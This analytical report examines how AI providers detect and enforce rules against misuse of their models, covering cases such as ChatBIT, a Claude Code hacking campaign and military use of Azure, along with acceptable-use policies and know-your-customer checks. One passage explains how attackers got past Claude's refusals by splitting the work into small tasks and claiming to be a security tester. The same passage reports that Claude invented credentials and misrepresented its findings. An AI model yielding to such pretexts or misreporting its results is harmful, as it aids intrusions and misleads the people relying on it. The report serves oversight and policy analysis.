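The problem took time to fix. An email in the court record, from correspondence between Anthropic and the Department of War that began in December 2025, describes it as "now almost resolved". Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly in their case against the company. The court found no evidence in the record that the CDC thought the limits malicious or negligent, or was dissatisfied with how Anthropic resolved the issue. The CDC could get the provider's attention, but a rural clinic with the same problem might conclude that the model was bad at medicine.

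### What threat reports leave out

Anthropic's misuse report is good evidence that a provider with access to prompts can find serious abuse. It covers seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and weapons, and describes both suspected state-sponsored groups and lone criminals. Investigators of weapons programmes have historically relied on recovered hardware and public sources, but a provider may be able to read the design work.

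The report is much weaker evidence of how well detection works overall. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The case studies do not show how much misuse occurred on the service, how many cases the company missed, or how many innocent users its systems flagged. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the published cases include nearly all of the serious ones or only a small fraction.

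Anthropic observes that actors who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, since more capable ones make their requests look harmless. Detected cases will therefore tend to overrepresent unsophisticated actors. Detection can also be slow, and it does not always stop the activity. Attackers used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks, and the operator of a platform for researchers in unsupported regions regained access within days of a ban.

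A provider could fairly easily publish some of the missing numbers, such as how many alarms its classifiers raised and what share its reviewers upheld, broken down by type of customer. Missed cases are harder to count, because somebody has to look for misuse among conversations that raised no alarm. Tamkin and colleagues made a start in 2024 by having a Claude model rate conversations for signs of harm and comparing its ratings with the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers. Across clusters, the two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and 60% in one about an extremely sexual and violent novel.

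Those percentages only roughly measure missed cases, because the study treated the Claude model's ratings as correct, and the model and the classifiers could both miss the same harmful conversation. A conversation the classifiers missed also does not mean the user got what they asked for, since Claude may have refused.

Human reviewers could check a random sample of requests instead, but misuse may be too rare for this to work well. At the hypothetical rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 requests would contain about one that broke the rules. If that request looked like a question about lorries, the reviewer would probably pass it.

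## What is known about models put to uses their providers did not know of or had forbidden?

Journalists uncovered most of the known cases in which a general-purpose model was used in a way its provider had forbidden or did not know about. Five cases are documented well enough to compare, and a provider discovered only one of them through its own monitoring, a hacking campaign run through Claude.

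Not all of the five uses broke a rule. Meta's terms forbade military use of Llama when researchers linked to China's army built a military tool on it. The Israeli military, and reportedly the Pentagon, got OpenAI's models from Microsoft under Microsoft's terms, while OpenAI's own policy still barred military use. Anthropic's terms appear to have allowed the reported use of Claude in a US operation in Venezuela, and the dispute is over a question someone at Anthropic asked about it.

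### A military chatbot built on Llama

In 2024 six Chinese researchers from three institutions described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work. Two of the institutions are under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's army. The Reuters story *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that the team further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on 100,000 military dialogue records. The researchers planned to explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

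Meta's terms prohibited using its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by China's army was unauthorised. Meta also said it took measures to prevent misuse, but it had few ways to enforce its terms because the weights were public. In a second statement, included in Profit's copy of the story, Meta called the role of one outdated American model irrelevant compared with China's own spending on AI. In the replies that Reuters quoted, Meta did not say whether it had known about ChatBIT before the reporters asked.

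Meta could have known about this use, because the researchers had published their work in a Chinese journal. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) cites the March 2024 issue of *National Defense Technology*, while Reuters dates the paper to June. Accounts also differ on which version of Llama the team used. One copy of the Reuters story names Llama 2 but gives its release date as February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama, so the first version seems more likely. The version could matter in a legal dispute because terms can change between releases, though Montgomery's statement covered all of Meta's models.

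Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not specify whether it had entered service. Cheung reports that it beat Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference answer. ChatBIT also correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong. These results are weak evidence that ChatBIT would be useful to a commander.

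Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most such models. The comparison is a little unfair, because further training builds on what a model has already learned, and according to Cheung this one had already been trained on about a trillion tokens.

Cheung found more research of this kind. Staff at the aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 in a simulation of radar jamming, where it raised the score for jamming strategies by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at an institute under the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated forces, and police in the city of Yueqing were studying language models for use in their work. Cheung describes models as "deployed" for policing and electronic warfare, but a set of papers and a simulation is not enough evidence for that.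 The papers do show that Meta's ban had not kept Llama out of Chinese military research. A few days after the Reuters story, Meta announced its own military partnerships. Fortune (2024) thought there were too many of them to have been assembled in response.

### A hacking campaign that Anthropic found

Anthropic was in a much better position to see how hackers misused Claude, because their requests ran through its own servers. In November 2025 the company reported that it had detected the activity in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few of the decisions.

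Anthropic's terms forbade this, and Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The attackers avoided refusals by splitting the operation into small technical tasks and telling Claude that it worked for a security firm testing a client's defences. Their activity across accounts and over time exposed them, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

Over about ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and the authorities. It did not name the victims or publish technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security firms could have used to check its attribution. The 80 to 90% figure is an estimate of how much of the work Claude did and does not measure the quality of that work. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had stolen.

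Anthropic could also read the requests from the accounts used in two 2026 cases, both described in its later misuse report. One involved developers of armed-drone software, and the other involved someone who was probably buying for Russian defence customers.

### Phone calls on Microsoft's cloud

In January 2025, +972 Magazine published *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, an investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language site Local Call that drew on leaked files from Israel's defence ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. It reported that dozens of army units had bought services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Translation made up about half of the ministry's average monthly use of Microsoft's AI services in the first year of the war in Gaza, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter. By March 2024, the army was using 64 times as much of these AI services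 as in the month before the war.

The files recorded what the units bought but not how they used it. About a third of the purchases were for systems cut off from the internet, which led +972 Magazine to suspect operational uses such as combat and intelligence. The files did not show whether GPT-4 ran on those systems.

For the Associated Press investigation *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) interviewed an Israeli intelligence officer who worked with the systems. He said the military used Azure to compile material from mass surveillance, including phone calls and texts, which it transcribed and translated. Analysts could then cross-check the results with Israel's own targeting systems. An intelligence officer also described targeting mistakes caused by wrong machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew, though the report does not tie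 those errors to a Microsoft or OpenAI product. The military responded that its analysts examine targets independently, together with high-ranking officers.

Microsoft's terms required customers to keep AI under human oversight and barred uses that inflict harm on people, which, read literally, is an odd condition for a military customer. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of a review in which it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm. It had found no evidence that its technology had harmed anyone in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms. The same statement acknowledged that Microsoft could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Microsoft would not say whether it had consulted the Israeli military during the review, according to an AP report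 carried by Fortune.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that a military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered by mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibited this too. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling, and within seven weeks it cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees that the company had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He also acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

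Neither review opened the ministry's files. The September findings came from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. Many of those records presumably existed in May, when the first review searched generally for harm in Gaza and found nothing. The main change by September was that the Guardian had told Microsoft what to look for. Investigators could now search for one unit's stored phone calls, which gave them particular accounts and data centres to check.

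Some of Microsoft's staff may have known more than its head office did. Between October 2023 and June 2024, the ministry bought 19,000 hours of engineering support from the company, according to +972 Magazine. An officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, recalled Azure employees visiting an army base before the war to discuss building a surveillance system on the company's cloud. If his account is right, those employees knew about the planned surveillance use without reading any customer files.

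Microsoft seems to recognise the problem in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Among other changes, the company is reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the US, and it has opened an anonymous channel for concerns about how customers use its technology. The summary does not explain what went wrong with the clearances. One possibility is that cleared employees could not tell their managers what they had seen.

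The surveillance may have continued after the cut-off, with the data moved elsewhere. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, according to part of the story reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft has not disclosed which services it suspended and which the unit can still use, as Access Now and other organisations complained in a joint letter. Nobody working for Microsoft examined the recordings, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* also points out, so the company has not established what the unit did with them or what part AI played. The breach Microsoft acted on largely concerned data storage, so this case is only partly about a general-purpose model.

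### OpenAI's models under Microsoft's terms

The Israeli army began buying GPT-4 in August 2023. OpenAI's policy then prohibited "military and warfare" uses, wording the company dropped in January 2024. But the army bought the model from Microsoft, whose terms contained no such ban. OpenAI told reporters that it had no partnership with the Israeli military. This was consistent with the documents but did not establish whether OpenAI had known about the purchases, and the company did not answer +972 Magazine's questions about that.

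Microsoft was also promoting OpenAI's models to the US military. On 17 October 2023, Nehemiah Kuhns, a Microsoft technology specialist, gave a presentation at Los Angeles Air Force Base. A slide suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training "battle management systems", software that helps commanders direct sensors and weapons. It also suggested using Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's version of OpenAI's service, to analyse images and video for surveillance. Alethia Labs, a contractor that ran AI courses for the Pentagon, left the slides on its public website, where Google indexed them. Poulson's *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* describes the find, and The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* brought the pitch to a wider audience in April 2024.

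OpenAI told Poulson that it had taken no part in the presentation and had not discussed the proposed uses with US defence agencies. Microsoft described these as potential uses, informed by conversations with customers. There is no public evidence that the military trained a battle management system on DALL-E images, and OpenAI said it had no evidence of its models being used for the surveillance described on the slide.

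According to a WIRED investigation that Gizmodo summarised in 2026, the Pentagon was experimenting with Azure OpenAI in 2023, and Microsoft confirmed that it had made the service available to the US government that year under its own terms. Briefly's *OpenAI Had Banned Military Use* quotes WIRED's account that some OpenAI employees discovered the tests for themselves and some were unsure whether their company's policy applied to Microsoft.

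Microsoft announced in June 2023 that it would sell GPT-4 to US government agencies, and Poulson notes that Bloomberg's coverage named a Pentagon agency that would experiment with it. OpenAI, or at least its management, could therefore have learned of a military customer from the news.

Whether the Pentagon broke a rule depends on whose terms governed the sale, and neither company would tell Poulson which did. OpenAI replied that it did not offer opt-outs from its usage policies and referred questions about Azure to Microsoft. Microsoft would not comment on whether its military business violated OpenAI's ban. Kuhns had said on a podcast that federal customers could opt out of some of the guardrails on Azure OpenAI because of the nature of their work. If only Microsoft's terms applied, OpenAI's ban did not cover the customers of its main reseller, and readers of OpenAI's website could not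 have known that.

### Claude and the operation in Venezuela

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the US military had used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role in the operation is not publicly known. The model could have summarised intelligence reports or helped to plan the raid.

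Court papers describe what was probably the aftermath of the raid. In the memorandum that justified the action against Anthropic, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that the company's leadership had questioned a use of its technology "during a time of active military operations". Michael later explained that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had made a comment to a software vendor that supports the Department's operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls this the "Operation Incident". The court does not mention Venezuela or Palantir in its account of the incident, so the connection to the raid comes from press reports.

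The court's findings on the incident are narrow. Michael did not identify anything that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Both sides accept that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Department before the government moved against Anthropic that the company had no objection to the use. The administrative record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, about law or morality, or about something else. The court also does not explain how the executive learned of the operation.

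The use itself was probably within the rules. Anthropic's policy for the Department allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and Michael's memorandum calls the use "clearly permitted" under the contractor's terms. An operation abroad under human command would not obviously fall under the policy's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But compliance cannot be confirmed, because it depends on what the software did, which is secret.

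A provider that cannot see into a network has to ask someone who can, and here asking was held against Anthropic. Michael's memorandum cites the executive's comment as a sign that the company's "hostile posture" had grown worse, so another supplier might conclude that it is safer not to ask.

### Who found each case

The table separates the Israeli military's purchases of GPT-4 from the phone recordings, because different terms applied and different evidence exposed them.

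| Case | Position under the terms | Who made it public | Main evidence | Delay before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Meta forbade it | Reuters and Cheung | The researchers' own paper | 4 to 8 months after the paper |
| Hacking with Claude Code | Anthropic forbade it | Anthropic | Activity on its own service | About 2 months after detection |
| Phone recordings on Azure | Microsoft forbade it | The Guardian | Sources outside Microsoft | Unclear |
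| GPT-4 in the Israeli military | Microsoft sold it; OpenAI's policy barred military use | +972 Magazine and partners | Leaked sales records | 17 months after the first purchases |
| Azure OpenAI at the Pentagon | Microsoft offered it; OpenAI's policy barred military use | Poulson, The Intercept and WIRED | Slides on a public website; unnamed sources | 6 months for the slides, over 2 years for the tests |
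| Claude in Venezuela | Apparently allowed | The Wall Street Journal | Unnamed sources | About a month |

Anthropic found the hackers because it could read their requests and had people looking for patterns across accounts. In the other cases, outsiders relied on someone disclosing the use or a document becoming public. They cannot count on either. Alethia Labs took its material down after Poulson asked about it, and a Chinese researcher who reads about the reaction to ChatBIT may well leave the base model's name out of the next paper.

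The providers already had some of the information that journalists later found. Mednick and colleagues calculated from internal company information that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen to nearly 200 times its level just before the war. (The 64-fold rise in +972 Magazine's documents uses a different baseline.) Microsoft could have noticed growth on that scale without opening a customer's files. It could not have learned from the usage figures whether the army was translating intercepted calls or supply manuals, but it had reason to ask well before a newspaper did.

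### The cases nobody has found

All of this evidence has a selection bias because it includes only discovered cases, and misuse is much easier to discover on some routes than on others. As an invented example, suppose customers misuse a model 100 times on a service the provider monitors and 100 times on closed networks. Monitoring catches 30 of the first group, and leaks expose 2 of the second. The public record would contain 32 cases, 94% of them on the monitored service, and a reader might conclude that closed networks were far safer even though misuse was equally common on both.

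The same effect makes providers that disclose misuse look worse. Anthropic publishes what it catches, so its name appears in many reports of misuse. A provider that searched less thoroughly or published less would appear in fewer. Downloaded models might appear in the fewest, since a careful user of open weights leaves the provider nothing to find. ChatBIT became known only because its makers wanted academic credit for it.

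Reporters also tend to investigate wars and surveillance. If a clinic starts using a note-taking assistant to suggest diagnoses, newspapers are unlikely to find out, yet such changes of purpose could easily be more common than any use in the table. The large share of military cases is therefore poor evidence that armed forces repurpose models more often than other customers do.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, catching a second batch, and checking how many already carry a mark. If they mark 100 fish in a lake and 20 of the next 100 they catch have marks, the lake holds roughly 500. In principle, one could treat the cases that providers detect and those that journalists uncover as two such catches. But no case in the table appears in both, and an overlap of zero gives no upper limit on the total. The method also assumes that either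 source could find any case, whereas providers cannot monitor a closed military network.

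## What do acceptable-use policies forbid, and how are they enforced?

An acceptable-use policy has no legal force by itself. A provider makes it binding by attaching it to the terms of service that a customer accepts when opening an account, or to the copyright licence that comes with downloaded weights. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers. Fifteen were part of the terms of service, five were in a model licence, and ten were separate documents. Many developers also publish a model card, a fact sheet that may list uses outside the model's intended scope. Users who ignore a model card don't breach an agreement, because the card is not a contract.

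### What 30 policies forbid

Klyman read each policy line by line, listed every distinct use it prohibited, and then reread every policy against the complete list. Two restrictions counted as the same only if their wording was nearly identical. This produced a list of 127 restrictions and a grid showing which developers had each one as of April 2024.

Restrictions on misinformation and harassment were the most common, each appearing in 26 policies. Twenty-one policies named harm to children, nine named political content and seven named weapons. Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 restrictions, followed by Cohere and OpenAI with 46 each. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, which makes the Falcon models, had six.

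A policy that lists more prohibited uses is not necessarily stricter, because all 30 policies forbid illegal uses. The nine that do not mention harm to children, for example, still rule out child abuse material. Klyman suggests that misinformation ranks so high because some developers care more about political and reputational risk than about harm or liability. A simpler explanation is that most misinformation is legal, so a developer that wants to ban it has to name it.

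Developers of open-weight models listed more restrictions on average than developers of closed ones (24.5 against 20), although they have the least power to enforce them. Many open-weight developers reuse standard licences that already contain a long list of restrictions. Klyman also points out that a ban has less downside for a developer that cannot enforce it against individual users anyway.

Some of the bans are very broad. Meta's policy for Llama 2 forbids uses that risk death or injury, including the operation of "critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery", but does not define critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. Klyman thinks Meta could plausibly object to a robotics company using Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot.

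### People outside the contract

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud company, a reseller or someone else's software. But a contract generally binds only those who have agreed to it. Suppose a cloud company sells access to a model to a software firm, which builds a note-taking assistant and sells it to a hospital. A nurse who logs in with a hospital password may have agreed only to the hospital's computer rules. If the nurse asks the assistant for diagnoses, the model's provider probably has no contract with the nurse to enforce. It would have to complain to the cloud company, which would have to contact the software firm, which would have to contact the hospital.

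Providers try to close this gap with pass-through terms, which make each customer responsible for how its own customers use the model. Under Llama 2's policy, the licensee agrees not to use the model, "or allow others to use" it, for the listed purposes. This works only if every company in the chain copies the restrictions into its own terms and checks on its customers. It seems to have failed with Azure OpenAI, where Microsoft, the first company in the chain, sold OpenAI's models under terms that did not include OpenAI's military ban.

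Enforcement is harder for cloud companies that sell models from many developers, because the developers' policies differ. At the time of Klyman's study, Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven of the 30 developers. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on less than 60% of the 127 restrictions, where a match means that both policies included a restriction or both left it out. To enforce all seven policies, Amazon would have to run different checks for each model or hold every customer to the strictest rule in each category. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies were using the available tools to enforce developers' policies. Their private contracts with developers may also contain different restrictions from the published ones.

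Licences for open weights also have weaknesses. They are copyright licences, and it is unclear whether copyright protects a trained model. If it does not, someone who got the weights from a third party could argue that they never needed the developer's permission. Responsible AI Licenses are a family of standard licences with use restrictions. Klyman also cites an argument that a company receiving a model under one of these licences has no duty to enforce the restrictions against the people it passes the model to, and that the developer cannot sue those people itself. A shorter post from April 2024, also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, adds that nobody had yet tested the legality of enforcing these restrictions and that few people would be paid to try.

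The licences still have some effect. Klyman expects most companies to obey them because corporate lawyers prefer to avoid the legal risk of a breach, and most individual users have no interest in the forbidden uses. The legal risk was smaller for the researchers who built ChatBIT on Meta's Llama for China's army.

### Rules that depend on the customer

Some policies already use contract terms to tailor oversight to the context of use. Anthropic's earlier *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June 2024, lists seven high-risk areas, including healthcare, insurance, hiring and legal advice. If a business uses Claude to advise consumers in one of these areas, or to make decisions about an individual, a qualified professional must review the output first. The business must also tell its customers that it uses AI. Anthropic wrote these rules without seeing any particular use, but the business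 must recognise that they apply and pay for the professional. Anthropic could rarely tell whether a professional had read the output.

The same policy barred police from using Claude for law enforcement, apart from exceptions such as back-office work and searches for missing people. The back-office exception explicitly covered summarising documents, so a police force could have used Claude to summarise incident reports, though perhaps not if a supervisor then relied on a summary to decide whether someone was in danger. In 2025, Anthropic clarified the wording of the section on police without changing what it allowed.

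The 2024 policy lets Anthropic sign contracts with a government customer that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", provided Anthropic judges the restrictions and safeguards adequate. The clause was still there in March 2026, according to *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas objects that the clause creates a two-tier system with Anthropic as the only judge.

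The tiers can differ greatly. The 2024 public policy forbade breaking into computer systems, while the policy for the US Department of War allowed offensive cyber operations. Such exceptions may be reasonable, because a government agency may have legal powers that a private customer lacks. But the public cannot learn from the published policy what a particular agency is allowed to do.

### Military terms since 2023

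Four large providers have changed or qualified their positions on military use in different ways.

| Date | Provider | Published position |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | Bans "military and warfare" uses |
| July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2's policy bans military, warfare and espionage uses |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Deletes the words "military and warfare" but still bans work on weapons |
| April 2024 | Google | Its generative AI policy bans tracking people without consent but does not name weapons |
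| June 2024 | Anthropic | Bans work on weapons and "battlefield management applications", but allows tailored contracts for governments |
| November 2024 | Meta | Announces partnerships for military use of Llama |
| February 2025 | Google | Removes from its AI Principles a 2018 pledge not to pursue AI for weapons |

Klyman cites reports that OpenAI changed its policy to allow partnerships with militaries. The change also made the policy harder to enforce. A provider or reseller could usually apply the old ban from the customer's name alone, but to apply the ban on weapons work, it has to know what a military customer does with the output.

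Anthropic made a similar tradeoff with political content. Its 2024 policy banned campaigning and lobbying outright. In the 2025 update, Anthropic explained that this had also blocked policy research and civic education, so it now prohibits only deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. The narrower rule is fairer to a student writing about an election, but it requires Anthropic to judge why a user wants political material such as a leaflet.

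Anthropic's 2024 public policy forbade battlefield management and facilitating any act of violence against people or property, so the strike cell that ranked vehicles at the river crossing would have struggled to comply. The policy would have allowed the relief agency's request. But an army would probably negotiate its own contract, as the US Department of War did with OpenAI in 2026 to allow use for "all lawful purposes".

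### What providers disclose about enforcement

Providers publish their prohibitions much more readily than their enforcement records. In the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scoring of what AI companies disclose, only three of ten companies said how they enforced their policies, according to Klyman's post. A year later, ten of 14 gave at least some high-level details, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they gave users a reason for enforcement actions. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its generative AI policy.

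*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on five questions about their acceptable-use policies, and the average was 69%. All 13 earned the points for stating who may use the model and for what. They earned only 19 of a possible 39 points on the other three questions, which covered how a company enforces its policy, how often it does so, and whether the rules differ between regions. Anthropic earned all three of those points and Meta earned none.

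OpenAI now discloses less about enforcement than it did in 2024, when it described classifiers, human reviewers and penalties ranging from warnings to bans. For OpenAI's o3 model, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) quotes only a line about refusing to generate images that may break the rules. The 2025 index dropped its questions about appeals and about giving reasons for enforcement decisions, so we can't tell whether companies have become more or less open about appeals. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report to the index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

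Twice a year, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it has banned. It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, August 2025). The total then rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). Part of the increase may come from a change in what Anthropic counts. The August 2025 page mentions only breaches of the usage policy, while later pages add breaches of other terms and of the rules on unsupported countries. This change cannot explain the jump to 11.4 million, however, because the 1.45 million figure already came with the broader description.

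The totals do not separate a spammer with a thousand automatic sign-ups from a weapons designer, so they are poor evidence of how well Anthropic detects serious misuse. The appeals are more informative. In the first half of 2025, users filed 35,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed about 1,000 bans, or 3% of those appealed. A year later, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or almost 11%. Most banned users never appealed. Some presumably knew they had broken the rules, but others may have just moved to a competitor, so the true number of wrongful bans could be well above 42,000.

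### Which remedies work against whom

Anthropic says it may respond to a breach with a warning, suspension or termination. A provider can also sue. Developers also try to prevent breaches by building parts of the policy into the model. Klyman describes how they remove some forbidden material from the training data and train the model to refuse requests for it. Users have found many ways around these measures. Researchers removed one model's safety training by fine-tuning it through the provider's API.

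A provider can ban an anonymous user of a hosted model immediately, but the user may come back. Anthropic's 2024 policy forbids banned users from returning through another account, but a determined attacker has little reason to comply. A lawsuit requires a name, which a company can sometimes find. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court, accusing them of using stolen customer credentials to bypass the safeguards on Azure OpenAI. It later named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft relied on laws such as those against computer fraud, so the case was not a simple test of whether a court would enforce an acceptable-use policy.

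A foreign army that has downloaded a model's weights has no account for the provider to suspend. To get damages in court over ChatBIT, Meta would have to prove what happened inside a military research institute, find a court with jurisdiction, overcome the immunity that states usually have in foreign courts, and then collect the money. If the army used a hosted service instead, as the state-sponsored hackers did with Claude Code, the provider could ban its accounts.

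A reseller is the easiest party to enforce a policy against, since it has a known address, a signed contract and a reputation to protect. But the provider may not want to use its strongest remedy, terminating the contract, over one customer's breach. That would also cut off every hospital and school that bought the model from the same reseller, and the provider would lose income. Microsoft used a more limited remedy when it disabled some services for one Israeli military unit but kept the defence ministry as a customer. It could do so because it ran the cloud itself. A model provider that sells through a reseller would have to persuade the reseller to disable the services.

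Some licences also protect the provider if the other remedies fail. Meta's Llama licences require users to cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model. This may make companies that use the model more careful, but Klyman objects that acceptable-use policies often put responsibility on people who cannot bear it. Someone in distress who asks a chatbot about self-harm is not the right person to hold responsible for what the chatbot writes.

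### Should providers enforce their policies strictly?

Testing a model for dangerous flaws often requires breaking its developer's acceptable-use policy. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers with such policies, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. A researcher who tries to make a model produce forbidden content can therefore lose the account needed for the work. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately in such cases. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed people to bypass its safeguards only for purposes the company had approved, so Anthropic could choose who tested its models this way.

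Strict enforcement can also harm people the policy was not aimed at. Klyman's examples are social services that advise drug users on reducing risks, and sex workers who might use a chatbot to answer clients to avoid harassment. To apply the rules more accurately, a provider would have to monitor its users more closely, which would reduce their privacy.

Klyman's deeper objection is that these policies lack legitimacy. Unelected developers such as Anthropic and Google decide which political leaflets or medical questions are acceptable. They write the policies without input from users or outside partners, largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. A large corporate customer may be able to negotiate looser terms, but an individual cannot.

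The main argument for enforcement is that public rules leave much of the work of setting and enforcing limits on use to the providers. When Klyman wrote, China required developers to prohibit 31 listed risks, such as subverting state power. The EU AI Act required providers to disclose their policies, but neither the Act nor the voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House required them to enforce those policies or ban any particular use. The laws of war bind an army whatever model it uses, but they do not specify what a model's provider must check. If a provider stopped enforcing its own limits, the decision would often be left to the customer alone, who is no more neutral than the provider when planning a strike.

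A provider can be strict about material that is wrong in any context, such as child abuse images. But when the acceptability of a request depends on its purpose, the provider will often misjudge it. The provider should therefore at least give a reason for each ban, have a person review appeals, and offer the researchers who are testing it a form of access that does not depend on its goodwill.

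## Can checks on customers' identity show how a model will be used?

A provider that cannot tell from a prompt what a customer is doing can still find out who the customer is. Banks have had to do this for decades under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, and AI companies and governments have borrowed the idea. Knowing who the customer is makes misuse alarms far more reliable, but it is weaker evidence of how the customer will use the model.

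### What banks do

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists the duties that US law places on financial institutions to stop money laundering and terrorist financing. The table pairs each duty with its nearest equivalent for a company that sells access to a model.

| Step | Bank | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Checks names and addresses against documents | Can do the same |
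| Find the beneficial owner | Looks for the people who really own or control the company | Can do the same |
| Assess the risk | Rates the customer by business, country and expected payments | Can rate business and country, but has to take the expected use on trust |
| Look harder at risky customers | Asks where the money comes from | Can ask for proof of profession or references |
| Watch transactions | Compares payments with the expected pattern | Can watch prompts on routes where it sees them |
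| Report suspicion | Files a report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit | Has no general equivalent of FinCEN |

The early steps of banks' customer checks carry over well. Egan and Heim point out that a company will already have most of the documents it needs, because its own bank asked for them.

The way banks monitor transactions doesn't work well for AI providers. A bank sees the sender, the recipient and the amount, and a payment to a sanctioned firm may itself be the offence. If a hospital's account starts paying an arms dealer, the bank has something definite to ask about. A prompt is usually only a step towards something the customer does later, which the provider doesn't see.

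Even with better data, the banks' record is mixed. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for the first decade or so, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Reports then rose sharply, but customers became more evasive. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller sums. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Other customers hid behind shell companies. The Treasury responded with a rule that made companies disclose who controls them. The rule took effect in January 2024, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022.

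### Egan and Heim's scheme for computing power

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require know-your-customer (KYC) checks by compute providers, the companies that rent out the chips on which developers train AI models. These are mainly large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. At the time, US export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and cloud companies did not have to verify who was renting them.

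Identity checks would apply to customers who buy more than a set number of calculations. Egan and Heim suggest starting with a threshold of about the amount used to train GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models in 2023, and reviewing it regularly. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they can work out a customer's total without opening any files. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of capacity, perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, compared with outside estimates of around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4.

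A customer approaching the threshold would have to hand over:

- proof of incorporation, a registered address, and lists of directors and board members
- the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership
- a broad description of what the computing power is for, and, where relevant, details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it.

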